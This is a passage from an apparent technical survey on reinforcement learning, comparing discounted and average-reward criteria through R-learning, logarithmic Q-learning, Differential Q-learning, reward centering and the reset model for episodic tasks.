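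In small random grid tasks, Amit and colleagues found that a lower $\gamma$ gave more accurate value estimates when data were scarce, even though they measured accuracy at $\gamma = 0.99$. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters helped about as much. Both methods helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly through the state space, which made a short sample unrepresentative of the whole.

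Amit and colleagues also trained TD3, a neural-network method for continuous actions, on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored it by undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, the best $\gamma$ was around 0.99. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better. The results varied widely between robots, so they recommend searching for the best $\gamma$ separately for each task and amount of data.

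The penalty acts only when the agent visits a state, so rarely visited states, whose estimates are the least reliable, get the weakest correction. Swaroop, Pan and colleagues similarly prove that when an agent plans with an estimated model, lowering $\gamma$ most strongly regularises the state–action pairs with the most data, which can lead to poor performance.

### Why very low discount factors fail

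An experiment by van Seijen and colleagues shows how a low discount factor can make learning harder. The agent moves along a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end, and the reward is zero except when it enters a terminal state. Moving left is always best, but each action has a fixed probability of moving the agent the wrong way.

The researchers represented values with overlapping tiles, each covering 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. Updating one state under a wide tile also changes the estimates for its neighbours. Every version could represent any value function exactly, so a lack of capacity couldn't explain a failure. To rule out poor exploration, they updated every state and action in each sweep. They measured final performance between sweeps 100,000 and 110,000.

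A tile width of 1 is equivalent to the table, which worked at every discount factor. With wider tiles, performance collapsed when the discount factor fell below a threshold, and that threshold rose with tile width.

A common explanation involves the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Van Seijen and colleagues tested two versions of it:

- Low discount factors might fail because they make action gaps small. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times larger, but performance hardly changed.
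- The gaps might instead be too small relative to the values themselves. Extra rewards that raised every action value by 100 made the relative gaps much smaller, but again performance hardly changed.

The first result is expected. If the estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every later estimate by 100, so the agent makes the same choices.

Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the real problem is how much the gaps between action values differ across states. In a chain where moves always succeed and only the left end gives a reward, of 1, moving left from $m$ steps away is worth $\gamma^{m-1}$. Moving right is worth $\gamma^{m+1}$, because the agent must then come back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap between these values one step from the reward is 1.6 times the gap 49 steps away. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it is about 45,000 times as large. They suggest that minimising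 squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state. But the agent needs far smaller errors in the distant states to choose correctly.

### Logarithmic Q-learning

To test this idea, van Seijen and colleagues made the gaps more even without changing the optimal policy. In the simplified chain, the logarithms of the two action values differ by $2\ln(1/\gamma)$ at every distance from the reward, apart from the state at the far end. Their method, logarithmic Q-learning, therefore stores values on the scale

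$$f(x) = c\ln(x+\gamma^k)+d,$$

where $c$ and $d$ set the scale and starting point. The term $\gamma^k$ keeps the logarithm finite at zero. It also sets the smallest value that the agent can distinguish from zero, roughly that of a reward of 1 that is $k$ steps away. To update an estimate, the agent converts the next state's value back to the ordinary scale, computes the usual bootstrapped target, and moves the stored estimate towards the target's logarithm.

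Averaging logarithms and converting back underestimates the mean when outcomes are random. If a target is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, this gives 0.1, but the mean is 0.505. The method therefore does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale before taking the logarithm. It also learns separate value functions for positive and negative rewards, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the same optimal values as ordinary Q-learning, so it doesn't change the metric gap at a given $\gamma$. It only makes low discount factors more usable. On the full chain, it eliminated the collapse at low discount factors. This supports the hypothesis, although the gaps in the value function for negative rewards remained uneven.

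Van Seijen and colleagues then added the method to DQN to make LogDQN, and compared the two on 55 Atari games. They chose the settings on six of the games, trying discount factors from 0.84 to 0.99. The best value was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for LogDQN, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 and 25 decisions, or about 6.7 and 1.7 seconds of play. Discount factors of 0.1 and 0.5 brought no further improvement on the six games. LogDQN also performed strongly on the full set at 0.96. They doubt that a smaller metric gap alone explains LogDQN's performance, so the Atari results don't show how much of its advantage comes from the lower discount factor.

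### Recent results near a discount factor of 1

Most convergence proofs for policy-gradient methods assume that $\gamma$ is below 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) analyzes the case $\gamma = 1$, so the theory no longer requires discounting in every case, although training without it is still difficult in practice.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four widely used neural-network algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, on 15 simulated robot tasks without a time limit and scored them by average reward. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some of the drops were not statistically significant. In one version of a humanoid robot task, the algorithms' advantage over random behaviour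 shrank by 42% to 75%. The clearest exception was a swimming robot, where the advantage grew about eightfold for TD3 and SAC but fell by 89% for DDPG. Since average reward involves no discounting, a wider metric gap is unlikely to have caused such widespread losses.

Wan and colleagues give a more likely cause. In tasks like these, a policy's discounted value in any state is its average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is the same for every state, plus a part that depends on the state. Only the second part helps the agent choose between actions. With an average reward of 5 per step, the shared part rises from 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$ to 5,000 at 0.999, and small errors in approximating it can hide the differences between states.

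Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies in these tasks, caused almost all the combinations to fail. Raising the action values by 100 did no harm in the chain experiment, but here they rise by 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the networks learn from limited experience instead of complete sweeps.

*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting the average reward from every reward, which keeps the values small as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Wan and colleagues found that this made the decline much milder but did not remove it.

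*AdaGamma* (2026) describes a method in which the discount factor $\gamma$ depends on the state rather than staying fixed throughout the task. The agent links its actions mainly to rewards that follow soon after when $\gamma$ is low, but can still take account of much later rewards when $\gamma$ is high.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, found a case where removing the discount helps. Their agent adjusts the population size of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while the algorithm looks for a hidden string of bits. The score is the expected running time divided by the number of bits, so lower is better. For 300 bits, a variant of DQN scored 8.6 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6.0 at $\gamma = 1$, close to the optimal 5.75. Episodes can outlast the effective horizon of 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, since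 a good policy takes about 150 steps even with only 100 bits.

The advantage of $\gamma = 1$ depended on the rewards and the algorithm. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward to encourage exploration, the same agent did better at $\gamma = 0.99$ (5.99) than at $\gamma = 1$ (6.28). PPO with the original rewards scored about 8.5 at both settings. They attribute PPO's difficulty at $\gamma = 1$ to noise. Under one fixed policy, the variance of the summed rewards among episodes of equal length stayed near 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but grew steeply with episode length at $\gamma = 1$.

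## How do average reward and discounted reward compare?

A low discount factor can change which policy is best, and a high one can make learning harder. Average reward avoids this trade-off because it has no discount factor. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, Schwartz (1993) argued that researchers neither wanted discounting for its own sake nor needed it, and proposed an undiscounted algorithm called R-learning.

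### Schwartz's case against discounting

In a companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), Schwartz points out that researchers mostly plotted cumulative or average undiscounted reward to show how well an agent had learned. The mismatch that van Seijen and colleagues later named the metric gap was therefore already common in 1993.

Schwartz gives an example of a task whose states include Earth, Heaven and Hell. The action that is clearly worse in the long run has the higher discounted value at every $\gamma$ below about 0.998. This threshold would arise, for example, if that action earned 1,000 immediately and then lost 1 per step forever, while the other earned nothing immediately and then 1 per step forever. Their discounted values are equal at $\gamma = 500/501$.

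Even when $\gamma$ is high enough to favour the right policy, Schwartz describes two problems that can hold Q-learning back:

- Indifference means that good and bad actions have almost the same value. If the only reward is 1 and lies 100 steps away, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ setting off now is worth 0.366, and waiting one step first is worth 0.362. A small error can reverse the order, and an agent that waits now will wait again at the next step, so it may never reach the reward.
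- Ramping is the slow climb of the estimates from zero. With an average reward of 1 per step, they have to reach about 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Estimates for different actions climb at different speeds, which hides the true differences between them in the meantime.

### How R-learning works

R-learning keeps a table of action values, $R(s,a)$, and one extra number, $\rho$, which estimates the average reward of the current policy. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent makes the update

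$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \beta\left[r - \rho + \max_{a'} R(s',a') - R(s,a)\right].$$

If $a$ is the action that the table currently rates highest in $s$, the agent also updates $\rho$:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} R(s',a') - \max_{a'} R(s,a') - \rho\right].$$

$\beta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. The first rule differs from Q-learning by subtracting $\rho$ from the reward and omitting $\gamma$. Subtracting the average leaves rewards that average zero, so their sum doesn't grow even without a discount factor.

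Subtracting $\rho$ also penalizes wasted time. Suppose an agent earns 1 every 100 steps, so that $\rho = 0.01$. A step that achieves nothing then carries a penalty of 0.01, however far away the reward is. If the agent starts again after each success on a chain like the one van Seijen and colleagues used, a move in the wrong direction wastes two steps and so loses $2\rho$ at every distance. Under discounting, the loss from the same mistake shrinks with distance, and logarithmic Q-learning was designed to remove this unevenness. Schwartz adds that values which change linearly are easier to interpolate between neighbouring states.

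The second rule needs the table values because a single reward is a poor estimate of the average. In the same example, the reward is 0 on 99 steps and 1 on the last. With correct values, each of the 99 steps raises the agent's state value by 0.01 and the last step lowers it by 0.99, so the reward plus the change in value is 0.01 on every step. The agent skips this update after exploratory actions because they would usually lower the estimate.

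Schwartz also connects R-learning and Q-learning through geometric termination. Suppose that after every step, the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ and the agent stays in a final state that gives no reward. The average reward is then 0 for every policy, so $\rho = 0$, and the final state has value 0. The expected target in R-learning becomes $r + \gamma \max_{a'} R(s',a')$, which is the target in Q-learning. Average reward can no longer rank the policies in this modified task, so the ranking depends only on the reward the agent collects before the task ends.

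### Early experiments

Schwartz first compared the algorithms on a 50-state task with distant rewards, adding 1 or −1 at random to every reward. Q-learning never settled on the optimal policy. Schwartz attributes this to a fixed step size, but the discount factor of 0.9 probably contributed, since it gave an effective horizon of only 10 steps. But when Schwartz added 100 to every reward, R-learning stalled while $\rho$ climbed from 0 to about 101.

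A second task offered a choice between two loops. The shorter loop earned less per step, but its Q-values ramped up faster, so it looked better for a long time. R-learning learned about seven times as fast as Q-learning at $\gamma = 0.99$ and over forty times as fast at $\gamma = 0.999$. However, Schwartz designed the task to expose ramping, and Q-values that started near their final average level would have needed to rise much less.

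Schwartz had no proof that R-learning converges. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh (1994) derived several alternatives, including a variation of R-learning, from the equations that average-reward values must satisfy. Singh considered average reward especially natural when the best behaviour is a repeating cycle. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write in *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, part of their 1996 survey, that R-learning seems to have convergence problems on some tasks. Several researchers still preferred R-learning because average reward was closer to the problem they wanted to solve.

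Mahadevan compared R-learning with Q-learning in *To Discount or Not to Discount in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) and in a 1996 survey, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*. The survey tested both methods on a simulated robot and a grid with random moves. R-learning was quite sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck repeating a suboptimal cycle, but after fine-tuning it could outperform Q-learning on both tasks. Van Hasselt later remarked that discounted methods often do better even when measured by average reward, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the task and the tuning.

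### Gain, bias and a remainder

What do the two criteria have in common? If a policy has the same average reward $g$ from every starting state, its discounted value splits into three parts:

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + b(s) + e(s,\gamma).$$

All states share the first part, as in the robot tasks of the previous section. The bias $b(s)$ is the total advantage or disadvantage of starting in $s$, compared with earning $g$ at every step. The remainder $e(s,\gamma)$ goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. The formula is a shortened form of the Laurent expansion, in which the remainder is a series in powers of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

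A machine earns 4 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. After each step, it breaks down with probability 0.1 if it was working and returns to work with probability 0.3 if it was broken. In the long run it works 75% of the time, so its average reward per step is $g = 3$. The expected reward after $t$ steps is $3 + 0.6^t$ if the machine starts out working and $3 - 3 \times 0.6^t$ if it starts out broken. Adding up the differences from 3 over all steps gives biases of 2.5 and −7.5, so starting with a working machine is worth 10 more in total.

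With discounting, the values are $3/(1-\gamma) + 1/(1-0.6\gamma)$ and $3/(1-\gamma) - 3/(1-0.6\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | $g/(1-\gamma)$ | Value, working | Value, broken | Remainder, working | Remainder, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.43 | 1.71 | −1.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 32.17 | 23.48 | −0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 302.46 | 292.61 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 3,002.50 | 2,992.51 | −0.004 | 0.01 |

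As $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the part of the value that the two states share grows a hundredfold, while the difference between their values only rises from 8.7 to 10. R-learning stores the average reward separately in $\rho$, so its table only has to hold the biases, up to a constant.

The expansion also shows that when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a policy with a higher average reward has a higher discounted value, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the difference in average reward. If two policies tie on average reward, the one with the higher bias is better, and if they tie on that too, the comparison moves to the next term in the series. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a family of criteria that Veinott based on this order in 1969. Average reward alone misses some differences that matter, since an agent that wastes its first thousand steps and then behaves perfectly still has the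 best possible average reward.

The return within a step cap of $h$ steps also splits into $gh$, the bias and a remainder. For the machine that starts in working order, the return is $3h + 2.5(1-0.6^h)$. The remainder is small if the agent's distribution over states settles well before the cap. Dewanto and Gallagher use this as one of their arguments that test scores are closer to average reward than to discounted value.

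The metric gap therefore behaves very differently under the two criteria. Among the three routes in the first section, maximising average reward selects the third, and maximising discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ selects the second. The third route's return within the cap is at most 10 below the best possible, with the largest shortfall at a cap of 6 steps. The second route falls behind by 1 for every step beyond the sixteenth, so its gap grows without limit as the cap increases. Average reward is still the wrong criterion for a very short cap, where the long initial stretch without reward determines the return.

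### Averaging over the states a policy visits

A policy's stationary distribution, $d_\pi(s)$, gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. The average of the discounted value under these weights is exactly $g/(1-\gamma)$ for every discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, where $g$ is the policy's average reward.

To prove this, call the weighted average $V$. The discounted value of a state is its expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Averaging the rewards over $d_\pi$ gives $g$. If the current state follows $d_\pi$, so does the next one, so the average value of the next state is again $V$. Therefore

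$$V = g + \gamma V, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad V = \frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the machine's average is $0.75 \times 32.17 + 0.25 \times 23.48 = 30$, as the formula requires.

Naik and colleagues explain that if an agent starts from its stationary distribution, its expected reward is the same at every step. Call this reward $g$. The expected weighted sum of rewards is then $g$ times the sum of the weights, as long as that sum is finite and the weights don't depend on the state. Likewise, if an episode's length doesn't depend on the state, its expected return is $g$ times its expected length. If every policy could start from its own stationary distribution, a 10-step cap and geometric termination at $\gamma = 0.9$ would both give an expected return of $10g$ and rank policies by average reward. Real tests give all policies the same starting states, so the rankings can differ.

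Naik and colleagues warn that discounted algorithms may not maximise average reward at every discount factor. In their example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. If either choice returns the agent to the starting state after six steps, the average rewards are $1/6$ for taking the 1 and $1/3$ for waiting. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the average discounted values, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, are 0.33 and 0.67, so waiting is still better. But Q-learning compares the two actions only in the state where the agent chooses. There, taking the 1 every time is worth 1.02 and waiting every time is worth 0.06, because the high values in the waiting loop occur later, just before the 2 arrives.

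Policy-gradient methods can go wrong for a related reason. Dewanto and Gallagher give an exact formula for the gradient of average reward in terms of discounted values:

$$\nabla g = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,q_\gamma(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\gamma(s)\,\nabla\log d_\pi(s).$$

Here $q_\gamma(s,a)$ is the discounted action value, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in $s$. The first sum covers the effect of choosing better actions in the states the agent already visits. The second covers the effect of visiting different states, and algorithms usually leave it out because it is hard to estimate.

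In the loop example, raising the probability of waiting increases average reward at a rate of $1/6$, or 0.167. The first sum alone is $(2\gamma^5-1)/6$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 0.150, close to the true rate, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ it is −0.156, so the agent learns to wait less often.

### Does discounted learning have an objective?

Naik and colleagues argue that discounted reinforcement learning in continuing tasks, which never end, is not an optimisation problem. An optimisation problem ranks candidates by a single number, but a discounted-optimal policy is usually defined as one that does at least as well as every other policy in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose its action separately in each state. It may not exist among the policies the agent can represent when the agent uses function approximation, meaning a limited set of features or a neural network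 in place of a table.

For example, an agent runs a stall and its features don't include the weather, so it has to sell the same product every day. Ice cream earns 3 on a dry day, umbrellas earn 2 on a wet day, and each earns nothing otherwise. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9.

| Policy | Discounted value from a dry day, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Discounted value from a wet day, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Average reward |
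|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 20.4 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| Umbrellas | 6.4 | 13.6 | 1.0 |

Neither policy is better in both states, so the usual definition doesn't rank them, but average reward ranks ice cream higher. Averaging the discounted values over the stationary distribution, which is half dry and half wet, also puts ice cream ahead, by 15 to 10. By the identity above, this ranking holds at any $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues, following Sutton and Barto's textbook, conclude that under this objective $\gamma$ is only a setting of the algorithm and doesn't affect what the agent should maximise.

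Another way to get a single number is to average the discounted value over the states where the agent starts. Dewanto and Gallagher present this as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods. This average ranks every pair of policies, so a best representable policy can exist, but the ranking depends on $\gamma$. If the stall always opens on a wet day, umbrellas are better when $\gamma$ is below about 0.952 and ice cream is better above that.

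Naik and colleagues reject the start-state objective because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends, and the agent may never see its starting states again. That is a good reason not to use it for a data centre that will run for years, but a weaker one when the task is short. If the stall opens on a wet day and closes for good after 20 days, umbrellas earn 24.9 on average and ice cream earns 22.6. So the claim that discounted learning has no objective holds for the state-by-state definition, but for start-state objectives the dispute is about whether the starting states deserve that weight.

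### What discounting makes simpler

Discounted value theory works the same way for any finite task, but average-reward theory has to distinguish unichain tasks from multichain tasks. In a unichain task, every policy ends up in a single set of recurring states. In a multichain task, the final set can depend on the start or on chance. For example, a robot that may fall into a pit it can't leave has one average reward inside the pit and another outside, so a single $\rho$ can't describe both. Schwartz assumed that any policy under consideration has the same average reward from every state, but acknowledged that this may fail in practice.

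Average-reward methods also lack the contraction that makes repeated sweeps converge under discounting. Suppose an agent alternates between a state that gives 1 and a state that gives 0, so the average reward is $g = 0.5$. The correct bias is 0.5 higher in the first state. Starting from zero, a sweep that subtracts 0.5 from each reward sets the values to 0.5 and −0.5, and the next sweep returns both to zero. The estimated difference keeps alternating between 1 and 0 and never reaches 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and nothing subtracted from the rewards, each sweep replaces the difference $D$ with $1 - 0.9D$, which converges to the correct discounted difference of 0.526.

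In a unichain task, an average-reward agent can estimate the average reward as a single number, without generalising between states. Dewanto and Gallagher mention this as one reason why it might learn faster.

Discounted learning can get a similar benefit, according to *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 2002). The paper analyzes agents that evaluate a fixed policy by bootstrapping and estimate each state's value as a weighted sum of features. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the differences between states' estimated values under discounting converge to those under average reward.

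The two methods also learn in nearly the same way, provided that the discounted agent has a constant feature of suitable size to represent the shared part of the values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say the feature should grow roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Under their own update rule, it should grow as the square root of that, or about 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, because the feature's size both scales the change in the weight and multiplies the weight itself. Their main conclusion still holds with this correction. Earlier experiments credited average reward with faster learning, but some of that advantage may have come from poor scaling in the discounted agents. The result doesn't cover agents that change their policy as they learn.

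### Average-reward learning with a convergence proof

For a long time, the main average-reward counterpart of Q-learning with a convergence proof was RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 1998. Where R-learning subtracts $\rho$, RVI Q-learning subtracts a reference value taken from the table, such as the current value of one chosen state–action pair. The choice of pair matters, and a good choice may require knowing which states the best policy will visit.

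Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, removed the need for a reference. Their algorithm, Differential Q-learning, computes one error after each step,

$$\delta = r - \rho + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and uses it for both updates. It adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\rho$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. After an action that the table rates highest, this is essentially the error that R-learning uses for $\rho$. After an exploratory action, R-learning leaves $\rho$ alone, but Differential Q-learning can still learn. It compares the outcome with the value of the action the agent actually took, so a poor action with a correctly low value causes no error on average.

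Every update changes $\rho$ by $\eta$ times the change in the table, so $\rho$ always equals $\eta$ times the sum of the table entries, plus a constant. The proof substitutes this expression for $\rho$, which gives an algorithm of the same form as RVI Q-learning, for a task whose rewards are all shifted by a constant. The three researchers then extended the existing convergence proof to cover this algorithm.

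The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and that the correct values are unique apart from a constant. The agent must also shrink its step sizes suitably and keep updating every state–action pair, with no pair updated overwhelmingly more often than another. Under these conditions $\rho$ converges to the best possible average reward, and so does the average reward of the policy that takes the highest-valued action in the table for each state. The proof covers only tables, not the function approximation that motivated Naik and colleagues.

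Wan, Naik and Sutton tested both algorithms on a queue of customers waiting for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on their priority, and the agent accepts or rejects the one at the front. Over 30 runs of 80,000 steps each, the reward with both algorithms typically rose from about 2.2 per step, which an agent earns by accepting everyone, to about 2.6. The optimum is close to 2.7, and the agents explored at random 10% of the time.

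Differential Q-learning learned at about the same rate over a broad range of settings. RVI Q-learning did well with the best of the 88 possible reference pairs but poorly with some others, such as those in which all ten servers were free, which rarely happens. The experiment shows that an average-reward method can be less sensitive to its settings than R-learning, but it included no discounted agent for comparison.

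### Reward centering

*Reward Centering* combines the two approaches. The agent keeps its discount factor but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. If the estimate is exact, the values at $\gamma = 0.99$ become 2.46 for the working machine and −7.39 for the broken one, instead of 302.46 and 292.61.

The simplest estimate of the average reward is a moving average of observed rewards. When the agent learns about one policy from data collected by another, this estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data. In their robot experiments, Wan and colleagues instead updated the estimate with the bootstrapping error, much as Differential Q-learning does. This improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm they tested, and raised average reward by a mean of about 11% across the simulated robot tasks.

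In a task that never ends, centering doesn't change which policy is best, so it leaves the metric gap at any $\gamma$ unchanged. In the loop example at $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent with centered rewards still takes the reward of 1. Centering can narrow the gap only indirectly, by making it practical to train with $\gamma$ close to 1, where discounted value and average reward are more likely to rank the same policy highest.

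## Does average reward close the gap in episodic tasks?

Average reward measures reward per step, while the usual test score measures reward per episode. The two rank policies in the same order if every episode has the same length. In many tasks, though, the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends, and a policy with a higher average reward can then have a lower return.

### The case for average reward

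Dewanto and Gallagher give three arguments that the usual score is closer to average reward than to discounted value. The first is that the score converges to the expected return within the step cap as the number of test episodes grows. Dividing this return by the number of steps gives an average reward over a finite period, which approximates the long-run average. But the argument needs episodes of equal length, because otherwise the division can change the ranking of policies.

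Another argument, described earlier, is that experimenters fix the length of their episodes instead of drawing it at random. This is a reason not to use discounted value, but it doesn't show that average reward should replace it. The argument is also not quite accurate, because the fixed length is a maximum and episodes can end sooner. In CartPole, for example, an episode ends as soon as the pole falls.

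Their remaining argument is that the agent's distribution over states may settle before the cap. From then on, rewards arrive at the long-run average rate. The machine in the previous section settles within about ten steps. If it starts in working order, it earns 3.025 per step over 100 steps, close to its average reward of 3.

Now suppose that breakdowns and repairs are both a hundred times rarer. The average reward is still 3, but the machine probably keeps working for most of the 100 steps, and the expected return is 382.5. Another policy that earns 3.2 at every step has a higher average reward but a return of only 320. Choosing by average reward gives the wrong policy for any cap below about 1,240 steps.

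*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) measured how long the distribution of states takes to settle in three simulated robot tasks where a new episode starts whenever the last one ends. It took about two average episode lengths for a hopping robot and 24 for a humanoid. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the distribution kept fluctuating periodically and never settled.

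### Episodes of fixed length

*Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that a task in which every episode has exactly $H$ steps is a special case of the average-reward setting. The construction makes a separate copy of each state for each step and links the last step to the start of the next episode. The best average reward is then the best expected return divided by $H$.

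The copies also let the agent know how many steps are left. In the earlier choice between a safe detour and a risky shortcut, using the clock raised the average return from 0.5 to 0.6. With 12 steps per episode, the average rewards are 0.042 and 0.05, so average reward ranks the policies correctly. But an agent that maximised the undiscounted return and could see the same clock would find the same policy, so the improvement comes from the clock. Adding the clock makes the table 12 times as large.

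### Two ways to make an episodic task endless

When episodes can end early, the long-run average depends on what happens after the end. Dewanto and Gallagher compare two models.

In the absorbing model, the end state leads only to itself and gives no further reward. Every policy that is certain to finish therefore has an average reward of 0, so average reward can't distinguish them. The bias would break the tie correctly, since it equals the expected return when the average reward is 0. But with $\rho = 0$, the R-learning update is the Q-learning update with $\gamma = 1$, so using the bias amounts to ordinary undiscounted training.

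The reset model makes average reward informative by restarting the episode:

1. Replace the end state with a reset state. Every move that used to end the episode now leads there, with the same probability and reward.
2. Give the reset state a single action, which earns 0 and takes the agent to a starting state drawn from the task's usual distribution.
3. Leave all other states, actions and rewards as they were.

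Dewanto and Gallagher state two conditions. First, every stationary policy must be certain to reach the end, a condition violated by the agent that moves back and forth forever in the corridor. Huang similarly requires a finite average episode length, and notes that pole balancing without a time limit doesn't qualify because a perfect policy might never finish. Second, the task must have no inherent discounting within an episode, since average reward gives early and late rewards the same weight.

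Dewanto and Gallagher compared the models on GridNav, the grid-crossing task described earlier, and Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. One agent learned to maximise total reward in the absorbing model, and the other used a form of RVI Q-learning to maximise average reward in the reset model. Both had the same episode length and were scored by average reward over a finite time. They reached the same final score, but the average-reward agent got there faster.

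Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that the two models have the same optimal policy, which is true of GridNav only because of its rewards. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, so an episode of $T$ moves has a return of $2-T$, and the policy with the highest return is also the fastest. The experiment therefore couldn't show a conflict between a high return and a short episode.

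### What average reward measures in the reset model

Let $G$ be the return of an episode and $T$ its number of steps before the reset. After $n$ episodes, the agent has collected $G_1 + \dots + G_n$ in $(T_1+1) + \dots + (T_n+1)$ steps, where each extra 1 is a reset step. Dividing both sums by $n$ turns them into averages, and by the law of large numbers these converge to their expected values:

$$g = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (T_i+1)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\mathbb{E}[T]+1}.$$

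This is the renewal-reward theorem. It requires a finite mean episode length and a finite expected return. Successive episodes must be independent, but an episode's return can depend on its length. Huang proves the same relation by averaging the Bellman equation over the long-run distribution of states, and counts the reset step in the episode length.

The formula divides one average by another, which is not the same as averaging each episode's reward per step. Suppose an episode always earns 1 and lasts either one step or nine, with equal probability. With one reset step per episode, a short and a long episode together earn 2 in 12 steps, so the average reward is 0.167. The average of the two episodes' rates, $1/2$ and $1/10$, is 0.3.

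If the mean episode length is the same for every policy, average reward and expected return always rank policies in the same order. This covers geometric termination as well as fixed lengths. When episodes end with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, the expected return is the discounted value $v_\gamma$ and the mean length is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$g = \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}\, v_\gamma.$$

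Maximising average reward with these random resets is therefore the same as maximising discounted value. Similarly, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) describe in *Deep SPI* how resetting with probability $1-\gamma$ from every state produces the discounted state distribution. Average reward removes the discount factor only if the way episodes end doesn't already depend on it.

### When average reward has its own metric gap

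Suppose policy A earns 1 in an episode of two steps, and policy B earns 2 in an episode of ten.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return per episode | 1 | 2 |
| Steps per episode, including the reset | 3 | 11 |
| Average reward | $1/3 \approx 0.33$ | $2/11 \approx 0.18$ |
| Total reward in 30 episodes | 30 | 60 |
| Total reward in 330 steps | 110 | 60 |

An agent that maximises average reward chooses A, although B has the higher score. Its metric gap is 1, half of the best possible return. If each reward arrives on the last step of the episode, setting $\gamma$ above about 0.917 makes an agent that maximises discounted value choose B, so its gap is zero. Average reward has no parameter comparable to $\gamma$ that could be adjusted in this way.

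The last two rows of the table show when each measure is appropriate. If time is limited and another episode is always waiting, as for a delivery robot with a long queue of parcels, policy A is better. If the number of episodes is limited, as in a competition where each player gets ten games, policy B is better. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend the reset model partly because agents often play the same game repeatedly, but the right choice still depends on whether the player has a fixed number of games or a fixed number of hours.

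Wan and colleagues scored their agents by average reward, and in some of their tasks the agent could decide when to reset. Choosing A would be correct under that score, but most published scores are returns per episode.

Episode lengths can differ greatly between policies, as the hill-climbing car showed, and can also grow as the agent improves. Huang gives CartPole as an example of this growth, and found a sevenfold increase in an experiment with the hopping robot.

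In CartPole, too, policies with very different scores may have nearly the same average reward. The agent earns 1 per step and nothing during the one-step reset, so its average reward is $\mathbb{E}[T]/(\mathbb{E}[T]+1)$. A policy that lasts 250 steps has an average reward of 0.996, and one that lasts 500 steps has 0.998. The better policy has the higher average, but an agent could easily miss a difference of 0.002, even though the score doubles. If the reset took no time, both averages would be exactly 1.

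### Charging the agent for a reset

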